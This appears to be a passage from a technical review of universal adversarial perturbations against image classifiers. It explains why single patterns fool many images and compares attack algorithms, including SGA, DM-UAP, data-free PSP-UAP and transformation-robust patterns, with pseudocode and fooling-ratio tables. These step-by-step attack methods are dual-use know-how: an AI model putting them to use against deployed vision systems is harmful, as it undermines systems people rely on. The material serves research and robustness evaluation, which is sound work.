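The follow-up paper states this idea as a theorem. The theorem assumes that each image is at distance 1 from its boundary, that the boundary is flat nearby, and that all the normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Under these assumptions, there is a vector v with an l2 norm of at most √(e × m)/τ, where e is about 2.718, such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of all but a share τ of the inputs. In a linear classifier with L classes, the normals are differences between the classes' weight vectors, so m is L − 1.

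This guarantee is weak in practice. With 1,000 classes and τ = 0.15, it allows a norm of 347 times the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 50, the norm can exceed 17,000, nearly as large as random noise has to be. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that in deep networks the normals usually occupy more dimensions than there are classes, and they conclude that flat boundaries cannot fully explain how small universal perturbations are.

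### A few dominant labels

An optimised pattern can do better than a random mixture by pushing most images the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per label and an arrow from label i to label j if most images of class i moved to j. The graph fell into separate groups, and in each group nearly all the arrows led to one label. These dominant labels emerged even though the algorithm had no target. The researchers suggest that such labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

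This resembles the linear classifier, where all changed labels move to one class, except that a deep network has several such classes. An untargeted universal perturbation therefore often works much like a targeted one whose target class results from the optimisation.

### Curved boundaries

The second theorem in the follow-up shows how a pattern can change the output without pointing towards the boundary. It concerns the plane that contains the normal r(x) and a direction v at right angles to it. If the boundary is flat, v runs parallel to it, so moving along v never reaches it. If the boundary bends back around the image, moving far enough in either direction along v reaches it. The follow-up calls this bending positive curvature.

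In the theorem's curved model, an image crosses the boundary after moving sideways by √(1/κ − 1) times its distance to the boundary, where κ measures the curvature. That is about 10 times the distance at κ = 0.01 and about 5 times at κ = 0.04. If many images have positive curvature along the same direction v, one pattern can push them all across.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. Within a distance ρ of almost every image, any point beyond a certain quadratic surface receives a different label. The surface is the second-order approximation to the boundary at its nearest point.
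2. There is a subspace of m dimensions in which most directions are positively curved for almost every image. If one draws v at random from this subspace, then with probability at least 1 − β the condition uᵀHu / α ≥ κ‖u‖² holds for every vector u in the plane of r(x) and v.

Here H contains the second derivatives of the difference between the two competing scores at the nearest boundary point, with the sign chosen so that positive values bend the boundary around the image. The number α is the length of that difference's gradient. Under these assumptions, some single perturbation changes at least a share 1 − τ − β of the labels, and its l2 norm is at most

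ρ = √( 2 ln(2/τ) / m ) / κ + 1/√κ

The second term is roughly the sideways distance from the example. The first term accounts for images whose boundary lies partly behind the direction of movement and shrinks as the number of shared curved directions grows. With κ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 34 for m = 100 and about 18 for m = 1,000. The theorem makes no assumption about which way the normals point.

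Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature matrices at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images and kept the directions in which the average was most positive. When they kept only a small number of directions, the boundary was also positively curved along them for 1,000 validation images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions, at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs, fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images. Their optimised algorithm achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the span of the normals did clearly worse on the same network.

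The 85% fooling ratio is stronger evidence than the curvature measurements. The theorem requires a minimum curvature in most directions throughout a neighbourhood, including along r(x) itself, whereas the experiment measured average curvature along the boundary at single points. That difference does not affect the fooling ratio, which is well above the 50% that random vectors could reach if each image had one flat boundary. However, the ratio comes from one small network on small images, and with ten classes an image may have several boundaries close by, which would also raise it.

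*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, notes that a model's vulnerability depends on the distance to the decision boundary, so curvature alone does not make a model easy to attack. It describes the link between curved directions and vulnerable ones as a correlation observed in neural networks, and reports that universal perturbations lie mostly within the shared directions of high curvature.

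Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others, and in ordinarily trained networks the average curvature near the images tended to be negative. The theorem can still apply, because it needs only a limited set of positively curved directions, but boundaries do not generally wrap around the images. Adversarially trained networks had boundaries that were both flatter and farther away, so comparing the two kinds of network cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of distance. Paiton and colleagues searched for directions around each image separately and did not test whether different images share them. They also present their curvature measurements as an improvement on those in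 earlier studies, including the follow-up, which is a further reason to give the fooling ratio more weight than the curvature values.

### The perturbation as the dominant feature

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* explains universal perturbations by the features they contain rather than by decision boundaries. On this view, the network recognises the perturbation's strong features on almost any image, and the image itself acts as noise.

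The experiment feeds a network three inputs: the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum. For each input, the network produces 1,000 scores, one per ImageNet class. The experiment then computes the Pearson correlation between the sum's scores and those of each part. This correlation is 1 for two lists that rise and fall together and 0 for unrelated ones, so the higher value shows which part's scores the sum's scores resemble more.

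The first test of the method used VGG-19 and 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these, that photograph's scores also had the higher correlation with the sum's scores. Another test added Gaussian noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale. The scores of the noisy picture had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original, and almost none with those of the noise.

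When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the network's scores for the perturbed image followed its scores for the perturbation alone, and their correlation with its scores for the original photograph was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the scores more than the photograph did, but by a smaller margin. With per-input perturbations, the perturbed image's scores still resembled those of the photograph, even though the label had changed, and the network responded to the perturbations alone much as it would to noise. Such a perturbation seems to form the features of the wrong class only in combination with its own image.

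Part of this result follows from the attack's success. PGD optimises the pattern to produce "sea lion" on every background, so the background cannot matter much to the "sea lion" score. The correlation shows that the other 999 scores also follow the pattern. The main experiment used one photograph and one target class, and a faint pattern without a picture behind it is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs.

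If photographs act only as noise to the perturbation, as this account holds, it should not matter which photographs are used to compute it. One experiment tested this with targeted perturbations (ε = 10) computed on photographs from four collections and applied to ImageNet images. On GoogLeNet, the following shares of images moved to the target class, averaged over eight target classes:

| Photographs used to compute the perturbation | Images moved to the target |
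|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% |
| MS-COCO | 59.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 58.9% |
| Places365 | 60.0% |

The differences are far smaller than the variation between target classes, but plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well as backgrounds. A photograph may act as noise to the pattern, but the pattern has to be optimised against that particular kind of noise.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found similar signs inside the network. They converted a layer's activations into probabilities and computed the entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate and high when many contribute equally. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images had similar entropy. In the deep layers, the perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation fed in alone. The six other networks showed a similar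 pattern. This supports the idea of a dominant feature, at least for targeted perturbations and convolutional networks, which process an image by applying small filters across it. The main analysis used perturbations made with the method of the 2020 paper, so the effect may not be equally strong for every attack.

### What another model can learn from the perturbations

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* examines how much the pattern relates to the real class. A model may classify birds partly by non-robust features, the paper's term for faint regularities that occur more often in bird photographs but that a small perturbation can add or remove. A perturbation aimed at "bird" might contain such features or exploit a quirk of one network that is unrelated to birds.

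To tell these apart, one experiment used training sets in which only the perturbations indicated the label. Each image came from one of ten broad groups of ImageNet classes and was given a random target class, a perturbation aimed at that class, and the matching label. For example, a photograph of a truck with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird". A new ResNet-18 was trained on these images and tested on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

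| Source of the training images | Bound, 0 to 1 scale | Accuracy after training on per-input perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten groups | l2, 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet, ten groups | l-infinity, 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Universal perturbations therefore carry some information that applies to real photographs, but far less than per-input perturbations do. A test with the l-infinity perturbations suggests that this information does not come only from traces of ordinary visible features. Accuracy on real photographs was still 19.1% when the new labels were assigned so that visible features pointed to the wrong class.

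Accuracy falls as soon as images share a perturbation. With an l2 bound of 6.0, it was 74.5% for perturbations computed on single images, 57.1% for pairs, 34.3% for groups of 16 and 19.1% for groups of 256. Splitting the available change between two images doesn't explain the drop for pairs, because single-image perturbations with half the bound gave 76.6%. The shared pattern must therefore differ in kind as well as in strength.

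When magnified, targeted universal patterns contain shapes that people can recognise, such as bird heads or the outlines of cars. When random patches of 80 by 80 pixels were cut from the patterns and added to images one at a time, the most effective patches were also the ones that looked most like the target.

Universal patterns also keep part of their effect when shifted sideways or up and down, whereas per-input perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. The later study suggests that this is because a shifted photograph is just as plausible an input as the original, so δ should work on it too. If the model largely ignores position, shifting both the photograph and the pattern back changes little, so the shifted pattern must also work on the original photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute variety like that among the five GoogLeNet patterns,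 whose normalised inner products were below 0.1, to the many directions available in the curved subspace. The later study suggests that different patterns may often contain the same features in different places.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

The two studies of features measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The correlation experiment measures how strongly the attacked network responds to a pattern by itself, and it finds that universal perturbations look like features and per-input ones like noise. In the training experiment, which measures how much a new network can learn about a class from thousands of perturbed images, the network learns far more from per-input perturbations. A single bird-like texture can dominate every photograph, yet a new network trained on those photographs may learn very little about birds because it only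 has to memorise the texture. Training on a larger number of distinct universal patterns helped only slightly, but patterns for the same target tend to look alike, so this does not rule this explanation out. The paper on the training experiment describes the correlation analysis as complementary to its own and the effect of shifted patterns as consistent with it.

The geometric and feature accounts can also describe the same fact. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) builds on the curvature argument by analysing the curved directions further. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, the 2018 paper found that patterns meaningless to people can both cause errors and be essential for correct classification. If so, the shared directions are vulnerable because the network relies on them.

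The accounts differ in what they predict for the reversed pattern, −δ. If a pattern works by adding evidence for one dominant label, subtracting it should remove that evidence and probably change far fewer labels. If it works because the boundary bends around the images, −δ should change about as many labels as δ, since the theorem's conditions are the same in both directions. Anyone with a finished pattern can test this by flipping its sign. The result may well differ between targeted and untargeted perturbations, as the correlations did.

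### Evidence from transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Many current image models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and combine information across all of them. Their design has less built-in tolerance to shifts, so the argument about shifted patterns may apply less well to them.

Two studies from 2025 offer indirect support for the feature account. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) computed untargeted universal perturbations on CLIP image encoders, many of which are transformers. Earlier untargeted patterns had generally looked meaningless, but many of these resembled buildings mixed with nonsensical text. The paper reports that the patterns were closely related to the encoders' training data, as would be expected if they were made of learned features. However, the resemblance is a visual judgement, and CLIP differs from the older classifiers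 in both training and design.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) studied large transformers trained on microscope images of tissue. One perturbation made the models' internal descriptions of different images collapse, so that they no longer formed meaningful groups. It also worked on models other than the one used to compute it, and the authors suggest that separately trained models represent tissue in similar ways. The collapse is only weak evidence that the perturbation affects the models more than the image does, because the attack was designed to push these descriptions as far as possible from the originals.

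No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the measurements of boundary normals, shared curvature or score correlations on transformers. The geometric account remains largely untested for these models, while the feature account has some suggestive support.

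## Making the perturbation work on unseen inputs and models

A universal perturbation for a 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers, which PGD fits to a sample of images. Like a network's parameters, these numbers can overfit the sample, so that the perturbation fails on other images. They can also overfit the network that supplied the gradients. The stability theory of Jin and colleagues bounds the loss on new images in principle, but only experiments show how many images are needed in practice.

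### How many images a perturbation needs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed patterns for GoogLeNet from samples of different sizes. A pattern computed from only 500 images, which left out at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the labels of more than 30% of the validation images, compared with 78.9% for one computed from 10,000. This may be because a modest sample is enough to find the subspace shared by the boundaries around different images. Shafahi and colleagues found that the patterns became markedly more effective once the images outnumbered the classes.

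However, networks differ greatly in how many images they require, so the number of classes is not a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues ran stochastic PGD with 500 and with 10,000 images and tested each pattern on the network used to compute it. The table gives the fooling ratios on the validation images.

| Network | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.35% | 95.97% |
| VGG-16 | 81.70% | 93.45% |
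| VGG-19 | 75.74% | 92.94% |
| GoogLeNet | 41.68% | 90.70% |
| ResNet-152 | 23.44% | 90.75% |
| Average | 62.98% | 92.76% |

On AlexNet the smaller sample costs less than 4 percentage points, and on ResNet-152 it costs 67.

Overfitting may not be the only cause, because some of these runs may have stopped too early. With batches of 250 and 20 epochs, 500 images allow only 40 updates of δ instead of 800. Shafahi and colleagues ran 100 epochs on samples of this size.

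An experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the optimisation runs were unfinished. They computed patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and measured the average fooling ratio over six networks. Adding momentum to stochastic PGD raised this average from 37.2% to 54.3% with 500 images, but only from 67.3% to 69.1% with 10,000. Since momentum adds no images, a shortage of images cannot fully explain the 37.2% result.

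An evaluator can separate the two causes by also measuring the fooling ratio on the images used to compute δ. If the ratio is high there but low on held-out images, the pattern has overfitted and needs more images. If it is low on both, the run needs more updates or a better optimiser. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. both found that the benefit of extra images levels off, so doubling the sample once is a reasonable test of whether it was large enough.

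### What the signs throw away

Liu and colleagues traced part of the weakness of stochastic PGD to the sign step. Gradients vary between batches, and taking the sign of each one discards its size. Suppose one coordinate of δ has a gradient of 0.70 on the first batch and −0.01 on the second. The coordinate moves up by α and then down by α, ending where it began, even though the gradients sum to 0.69, which strongly favours increasing it.

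Their example has four coordinates, and the other three show the distortion more clearly. The last two rows show how far each coordinate moves if the program takes the sign of each gradient separately or the sign of the gradients' sum.

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the first batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Gradient on the second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
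| Sum | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Movement, two separate signs | 0 | 2α | 2α | 0 |
| Movement, sign of the sum | α | α | α | α |

If we take a separate sign step for each batch, the two steps cancel on the two coordinates that matter most. If the gradients stay constant, these steps raise the combined loss of the batches by 0.94α, while a single step along the sign of the summed gradients raises it by 2.15α.

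The paper calls this "gradient vanishing", although the gradients themselves are not small. Croce and Hein found a different problem in per-input PGD, where the gradient of a very confident network rounds to zero.

Very small batches can waste about half of the change that the bound allows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed over the images, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its sign is wrong 46% of the time with a single image, 38% with a batch of 10 and 6% with a batch of 250. With steps of 1 and a bound of 10, the pixel's change keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average is about 5.0 with single images, 8.5 with batches of 10 and 9.9 with batches of 250.

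Liu and colleagues found that the average fooling ratio over five networks rose with batch size at first but fell when the batches became very large, so the largest batch that fits in memory may not be the best choice. They explain the fall by analogy with training a network, where large batches tend to end at sharp optima. At a sharp maximum the loss is high but drops steeply on all sides, so a slight change of images or model is enough to remove most of it. The noise in small batches tends to move the perturbation away from such maxima.

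Another, simpler explanation is that larger batches mean fewer updates when the number of epochs is fixed. Batches of 2,500, for example, would cut the 800 updates to 80. Comparing runs with equal numbers of updates would show how much of the fall comes from sharp maxima.

### Stochastic gradient aggregation

Liu and colleagues designed stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA) to keep the noise of small batches without losing information by taking the signs of the gradients. It explores with a temporary pattern s and collects the gradients in a running total G.

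```
δ ← 0
for each epoch:
    for each large batch of images:
        s ← δ
        G ← 0
        repeat M times:
            draw a small batch at random from the large batch
            g ← average gradient of the loss with s added to these images
            s ← clip(s + α · sign(g)) to the range from −ε to ε
            G ← G + g
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(G)) to the range from −ε to ε
return δ
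```

For VGG-16, the large batch has 250 images, the small batch has 10, and M is 100.

1. The program copies δ into s and sets the total to zero.
2. It draws 10 of the 250 images and computes their average gradient with s added to them.
3. It moves s one step along the sign of this gradient, as ordinary stochastic PGD would do with a small batch.
4. It adds the gradient itself, with its size intact, to G.
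5. After 100 repetitions, it moves δ one step along the sign of G and discards s.

In the one-coordinate example, G is 0.69 and δ moves up. The program still takes a sign in every inner step, but those signs only determine where it measures the next gradient. Because s keeps moving, G combines gradients from many points around δ. Liu and colleagues expect this to lead δ away from sharp maxima, where the gradients at neighbouring points point in different directions.

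With 500 images and ε = 10, SGA raised the average fooling ratio over the five networks from 62.98% to 78.60%. Most of the gain came from GoogLeNet, where the ratio rose from 41.68% to 68.33%, and ResNet-152, where it rose from 23.44% to 52.12%. Stochastic PGD was weakest on these two networks. On AlexNet, the ratio rose by less than 2 points.

With 10,000 images there is less room for improvement on the network used to compute the pattern, so the results on other networks are more informative. A VGG-16 pattern from stochastic PGD had an average fooling ratio of 62.05% over all five networks, and SGA raised it to 68.17%. The ratio rose from 93.45% to 98.04% on VGG-16 itself, and from an average of 54.2% to 60.7% on the four unseen networks. For patterns computed on the other four networks, SGA raised the five-network average by between 4.8 and 5.3 points.

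Either of two changes to stochastic PGD gives at least a third of this gain with almost no extra computation. On VGG-16, it reaches 64.49% with a logit loss, and 65.10% with momentum and the clipped cross-entropy. Combining SGA with momentum gives 69.27%.

Zhang and colleagues reran both methods with batches of 125 and found a similar gain on VGG-16, from 60.91% to 67.10%, but SGA did slightly worse on AlexNet, with 60.66% against 61.50%.

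### Do extra gradients explain the gain?

SGA computes more gradients than stochastic PGD. For VGG-16, 100 small batches of 10 require 1,000 image gradients for each update of δ, four times as many as stochastic PGD. The ratio is two for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, where M is smaller relative to the batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues measured 89 minutes for SGA on VGG-16 and 28 minutes for stochastic PGD.

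To test whether the extra computation was responsible for the gain, Liu and colleagues changed the last step so that the program replaces δ with the final s instead of moving δ along the sign of G. This version computes the same number of gradients but does not use their total. The original version did considerably better, so extra gradients alone do not produce the gain.

The altered version is a weak baseline, though, because it amounts to stochastic PGD with batches of 10, where taking the sign of the gradient loses the most information. A stricter test would give ordinary stochastic PGD its best batch size and four times as many epochs. Until someone runs that comparison, part of SGA's advantage may come from a longer search.

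SGA also adds two settings to tune: the size of the small batches and the number of passes over each large batch. On VGG-16, Liu and colleagues got the best results with small batches of 10 and four passes, but they used small batches of 1 for AlexNet and 2 for GoogLeNet. An evaluator with a new model has to find suitable values on a separate set of images.

### Strengthening the model during the attack

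SGA changes how PGD uses the gradients, but the network and the images stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues change both, in a method they call DM-UAP (dynamic maximin universal adversarial perturbation). Before each update of δ, they adjust the network and the images slightly so that the network becomes more confident of its original labels. The pattern then has to overcome this extra confidence. Its objective is

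maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: (1/N) × Σ L(θᵢ\*, xᵢ\* + δ, yᵢ)

where θᵢ\* and xᵢ\* are the parameters and the image that minimise L(θ′, x′, yᵢ), subject to ‖θ′ − θ‖₂ ≤ ρ and ‖x′ − xᵢ‖₂ ≤ r. The labels are the network's own predictions. The limits ρ and r keep the altered network and image close to the originals.

The inner minimisation does not include δ, so it makes the network more confident on clean images rather than teaching it to resist the perturbation. The method is therefore not a game in which the network responds to the attack, despite the name "maximin".

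Finding separate parameters for every image would require storing thousands of networks, so the algorithm uses one adjusted network per batch. In epoch t of 20, it works as follows:

1. Set the limits for this epoch to t/20 of ρ and t/20 of r, so that the task becomes harder as the run goes on.
2. Take a batch of 125 images and restore the original parameters.
3. Lower the loss on the batch with ten gradient steps on the parameters, each a tenth as long as the current limit. Ten such steps can never exceed the limit, so the parameters need no projection.
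4. With the adjusted network, lower the loss again with ten steps on the images, projecting each image back within its own limit.
5. Add δ to the adjusted images, compute the gradient of the loss, update δ with Adam and clip it to ±ε.

AT-UAP, an earlier method from 2022, adjusts only the images. The table gives average fooling ratios from Zhang and colleagues' measurements on five networks, with separate averages for the network used to compute each perturbation and for the other four.

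| Method | 500 images, same network | 500 images, other networks | 10,000 images, same network | 10,000 images, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic PGD | 60.4% | 32.2% | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| SGA | 77.9% | 47.8% | 94.5% | 61.2% |
| AT-UAP | 86.6% | 48.7% | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| DM-UAP | 92.3% | 59.4% | 95.9% | 64.3% |

Zhang and colleagues report that, with 500 images, DM-UAP outperforms SGA by an average of 12.108 percentage points over all 25 pairs of networks, including the five in which the two networks are the same. More than two fifths of this lead comes from patterns computed on ResNet-152, where SGA did poorly with so few images. AT-UAP was a stronger competitor than SGA at this sample size, and DM-UAP leads it by 9.7 points. With 10,000 images, the lead over SGA shrinks to 2.8 points, so DM-UAP is most useful when images are scarce.

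DM-UAP also replaces sign steps with Adam, so a comparison with stochastic PGD does not isolate the effect of the adjustments. Zhang and colleagues' ablation gives better evidence of that effect. Leaving out both adjustments lowered the fooling ratio on all five networks. Adjusting the images first and then the network sometimes did worse than making no adjustment, and alternating between the two always did. Their explanation is that fitting the network to altered images distorts it, so it should learn only from natural ones.

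This method takes about five times as long to run as stochastic PGD, or 141 minutes on VGG-16. The attacker needs gradients for the network's parameters as well as its inputs, which takes a lot of memory for large models. Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting only some of the parameters for these models.

### Computing a perturbation without any images

An attacker who knows a network may have no suitable photographs. Data-free methods replace them with random noise. Cross-entropy is of little use on noise, which has no meaningful label, so these methods usually try to disrupt the network's internal features. One common objective is

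maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: the average over noise images z of Σ log ‖Aᵢ(z + δ)‖₂

where Aᵢ is the list of activations in layer i and the sum runs over the convolutional layers. A pattern that drives these activations far above their usual level is likely to drown out the features of a real photograph as well.

*TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) improved this objective in two ways. The first concerns negative outputs, which most convolutional networks set to zero, leaving no activation to increase. *TRM-UAP* works with the outputs before this cut-off and pushes the negative ones towards zero. Once an output rises above zero, it can grow along with the others. This change raised the fooling ratio by about 8 to 18 percentage points in tests with ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. Second, the method ignores the deeper layers, whose features differ more from network to network.

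*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* addresses the poverty of noise as training material. Its method, PSP-UAP, takes its images from the pattern itself. A universal pattern tends to have one dominant label, but different parts of it can resemble different things. The paper shows a pattern that a network labels "safe" as a whole, while crops from it receive labels such as "brain coral" and "puck". Each iteration goes through these steps:

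1. Add random noise to the current pattern.
2. Cut ten random regions out of the result and enlarge each to full size.
3. Add the current pattern to each of these ten images.
4. Rotate or rescale each perturbed image, or shuffle its blocks.
5. Change the pattern so as to increase the activations that these images produce.

The method is also meant to give more weight to crops on which the pattern has little effect. Each weight is the reciprocal of the KL divergence, which measures how much the pattern changes the network's output probabilities. The published loss places the weight w inside a logarithm, where log(w‖A‖) equals log w + log‖A‖. If the program treats w as a constant, log w has no gradient and the weight has no effect. The ablation shows that weighting usually helps, so the program presumably applies it in another way, which is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

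The next table compares PSP-UAP with methods that use 10,000 photographs. Each value is the average fooling ratio over the same five networks, with ε = 10.

| Network used to compute δ | Stochastic PGD | SGA with momentum | DM-UAP | PSP-UAP, no photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.38% | 62.05% | 64.26% | 71.52% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.56% | 75.90% | 73.94% | 72.39% |
| VGG-16 | 62.05% | 69.27% | 69.81% | 75.65% |
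| VGG-19 | 62.06% | 70.37% | 71.76% | 72.81% |
| ResNet-152 | 68.07% | 74.09% | 73.42% | 79.28% |

The figures come from three papers, so small differences mean little, but the data-free method, PSP-UAP, has the highest average in four of the five rows because of its results on unseen networks. Its perturbation optimised on ResNet-152 fooled that network on 85.65% of images, compared with 94.04% for SGA with momentum, but it fooled GoogLeNet on 76.00%, compared with 64.05%.

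PSP-UAP also rotates, rescales and shuffles its inputs, which is a well-known way to make per-input attacks transfer better. The photograph-based methods in the table do not, so we can't conclude that photographs are a disadvantage. A fair test would give those methods the same transformations. The transformations do need inputs with some structure, because they made the attack weaker when the paper applied them to plain noise.

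"Data-free" also means only that the gradients require no photographs. *TRM-UAP* still uses a substitute set of images to decide when to stop, and PSP-UAP regularly measures the fooling ratio for the same purpose. According to the supplement to *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, the transformation settings came from tests on 1,000 ImageNet training images, and the number of layers in the loss was chosen separately for each network. An attacker with no images would have to guess these values.

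The most serious limitation is that the method's success depends on the type of network. A PSP-UAP pattern computed on the transformer DeiT3 changed only 9.54% of that model's labels, about as many as random noise changes on some older networks. On ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, the figure was 86.57%. According to the paper, this is because its loss was designed for convolutional networks.

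### Surviving changes to the pattern

The methods so far assume that the attacker can add δ to each image exactly. This is unrealistic for a transparent sticker on a camera lens, which may be slightly rotated or change contrast with the weather. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, look for patterns that still work after such changes. For a random transformation τ, such as a rotation by 8 degrees, they maximise the average of

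L(θ, x + τ(δ), y)

over both the images and the transformations. The transformation acts on the pattern alone, because the camera still records the scene itself normally.

The simplest approach is to draw a few random transformations for each batch and follow the average gradient. Xu and Singh's own algorithm, RobustUAP, draws many more and keeps improving δ on a batch until an estimate of its robustness passes a set level. To estimate the share of transformations under which the pattern works to within ψ, with a probability of error of at most φ, it needs

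n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

samples. With ψ and φ both at 0.05, n is 738. Every gradient step then has to process 738 transformed patterns for each image in the batch, which is the main cost of the method.

The table gives results for Inception-v3 on ImageNet. Each figure is the share of randomly transformed patterns that still changed the labels of more than 60% of 1,000 test images.

| Random changes to the pattern | Standard universal perturbation | Simple averaging | RobustUAP |
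|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Scaling, small rotations, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| All five kinds of change combined | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

A result of 0.0% means that no rotated version of the standard pattern passed the 60% mark, not that the pattern stopped working altogether. Simple averaging solves most of the problem, and RobustUAP improves on it most when the changes are severe. Xu and Singh used an l2 bound, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for an l-infinity bound of 10.

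A pattern can also overfit to the transformations used to compute it. A pattern computed using only fog passed the test in 95.2% of cases with fog, but in 3.9% with JPEG compression and 0.1% with a mixture of rotations, shifts and similar changes. When Xu and Singh instead used a broad set of random changes to frequencies, shapes and colours, the resulting pattern passed in 78.8%, 73.3% and 58.3% of cases, respectively. A broad set is therefore the better choice for an attacker who cannot predict the conditions.

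The method requires differentiable transformations, which excludes some realistic ones. Xu and Singh had no equipment to print transparent stickers, so they simulated all their changes.

Some systems clean their inputs before classifying them, which changes the whole perturbed image. Zhang and colleagues tested three patterns against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Average fooling ratios were 37.8% for both stochastic PGD and SGA and 39.7% for DM-UAP, so the stronger attacks lost nearly all their advantage. These similar figures suggest that some of the remaining label changes come from the cleaning itself, and a control with clean images would show how many.

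### Transfer between classifiers

An attacker without access to the target can compute δ on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provided the first evidence that this works by testing every pairing of six networks with ε = 10. Fooling ratios on unseen networks ranged from 39.2% to 74.0%. The highest, all above 70%, came from pairs with similar designs, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. The VGG-19 perturbation had a fooling ratio above 53% on every other network, while the GoogLeNet perturbation did not exceed 46.2% on any other network.

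These figures are now mainly of historical interest and make a poor baseline. The original VGG-19 pattern fooled ResNet-152 on 58.0% of images. When Liu and colleagues reran the same algorithm on the same pair of architectures, the fooling rate was 28.49%, compared with 42.09% for stochastic PGD. Stochastic PGD was therefore clearly better in the rerun, even though its rate is below the 58.0% first reported for the older algorithm. Different trained copies of the networks may explain part of the older algorithm's drop from 58.0% to 28.49%, so only results from the same copies and the same code are safe to compare.

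Using several surrogate models might help, since a pattern that has to work on two networks cannot rely on features peculiar to one. Liu and colleagues averaged the losses of AlexNet and VGG-16, and the resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 63.47% of images, compared with 42.78% and 44.97% for patterns computed on either network alone. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the combined pattern fooled GoogLeNet on only 50.21% of images, less than the 54.16% for the pattern from AlexNet alone. The benefit evidently depends on details of the optimisation, such as how evenly the two networks contribute to the gradient.

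Transfer also depends strongly on ε. According to the PSP-UAP supplement, a pattern computed on ResNet-50 changed 29.0% of Inception-v3's labels at ε = 8, 42.3% at ε = 10 and 74.2% at ε = 16. A modest difference in the bound can therefore affect transfer more than the choice between most of the methods described here.

Transformers make transfer harder. Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on four transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-S and DeiT-B) and tested the patterns on the five convolutional networks.

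| Transformer used to compute δ | Stochastic PGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.53% | 45.51% | 48.62% | 54.58% |
| ViT-L | 30.05% | 39.23% | 45.07% | 49.95% |
| DeiT-S | 30.85% | 42.89% | 49.11% | 53.14% |
| DeiT-B | 32.82% | 35.89% | 36.62% | 39.50% |

Even DM-UAP stays below the 64.3% it averages between convolutional networks. The gap varies a lot within a model family. For example, DeiT-B is a much poorer surrogate than the smaller DeiT-S.

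There is less evidence on transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The ConvNeXt-B pattern from PSP-UAP changed only 13.94% of DeiT3's labels, but PSP-UAP also failed on DeiT3 when it had direct access to the model, so this result is little evidence about transfer. The transformation-resistant patterns of Xu and Singh transferred better. After random transformations, a pattern computed on Inception-v3 passed their 60% test in 35.1% of cases on the transformer ViT, and a ViT pattern passed it in 41.2% of cases on Inception-v3. Between convolutional networks, the rate was always above 65%.

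A low fooling ratio from a transferred pattern is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may be too different from the target. Liu and colleagues found that GoogLeNet kept its original label for 55% of images under a stochastic PGD pattern computed on VGG-16, but for only 9% under one computed on GoogLeNet itself.

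## Training models to withstand universal perturbations

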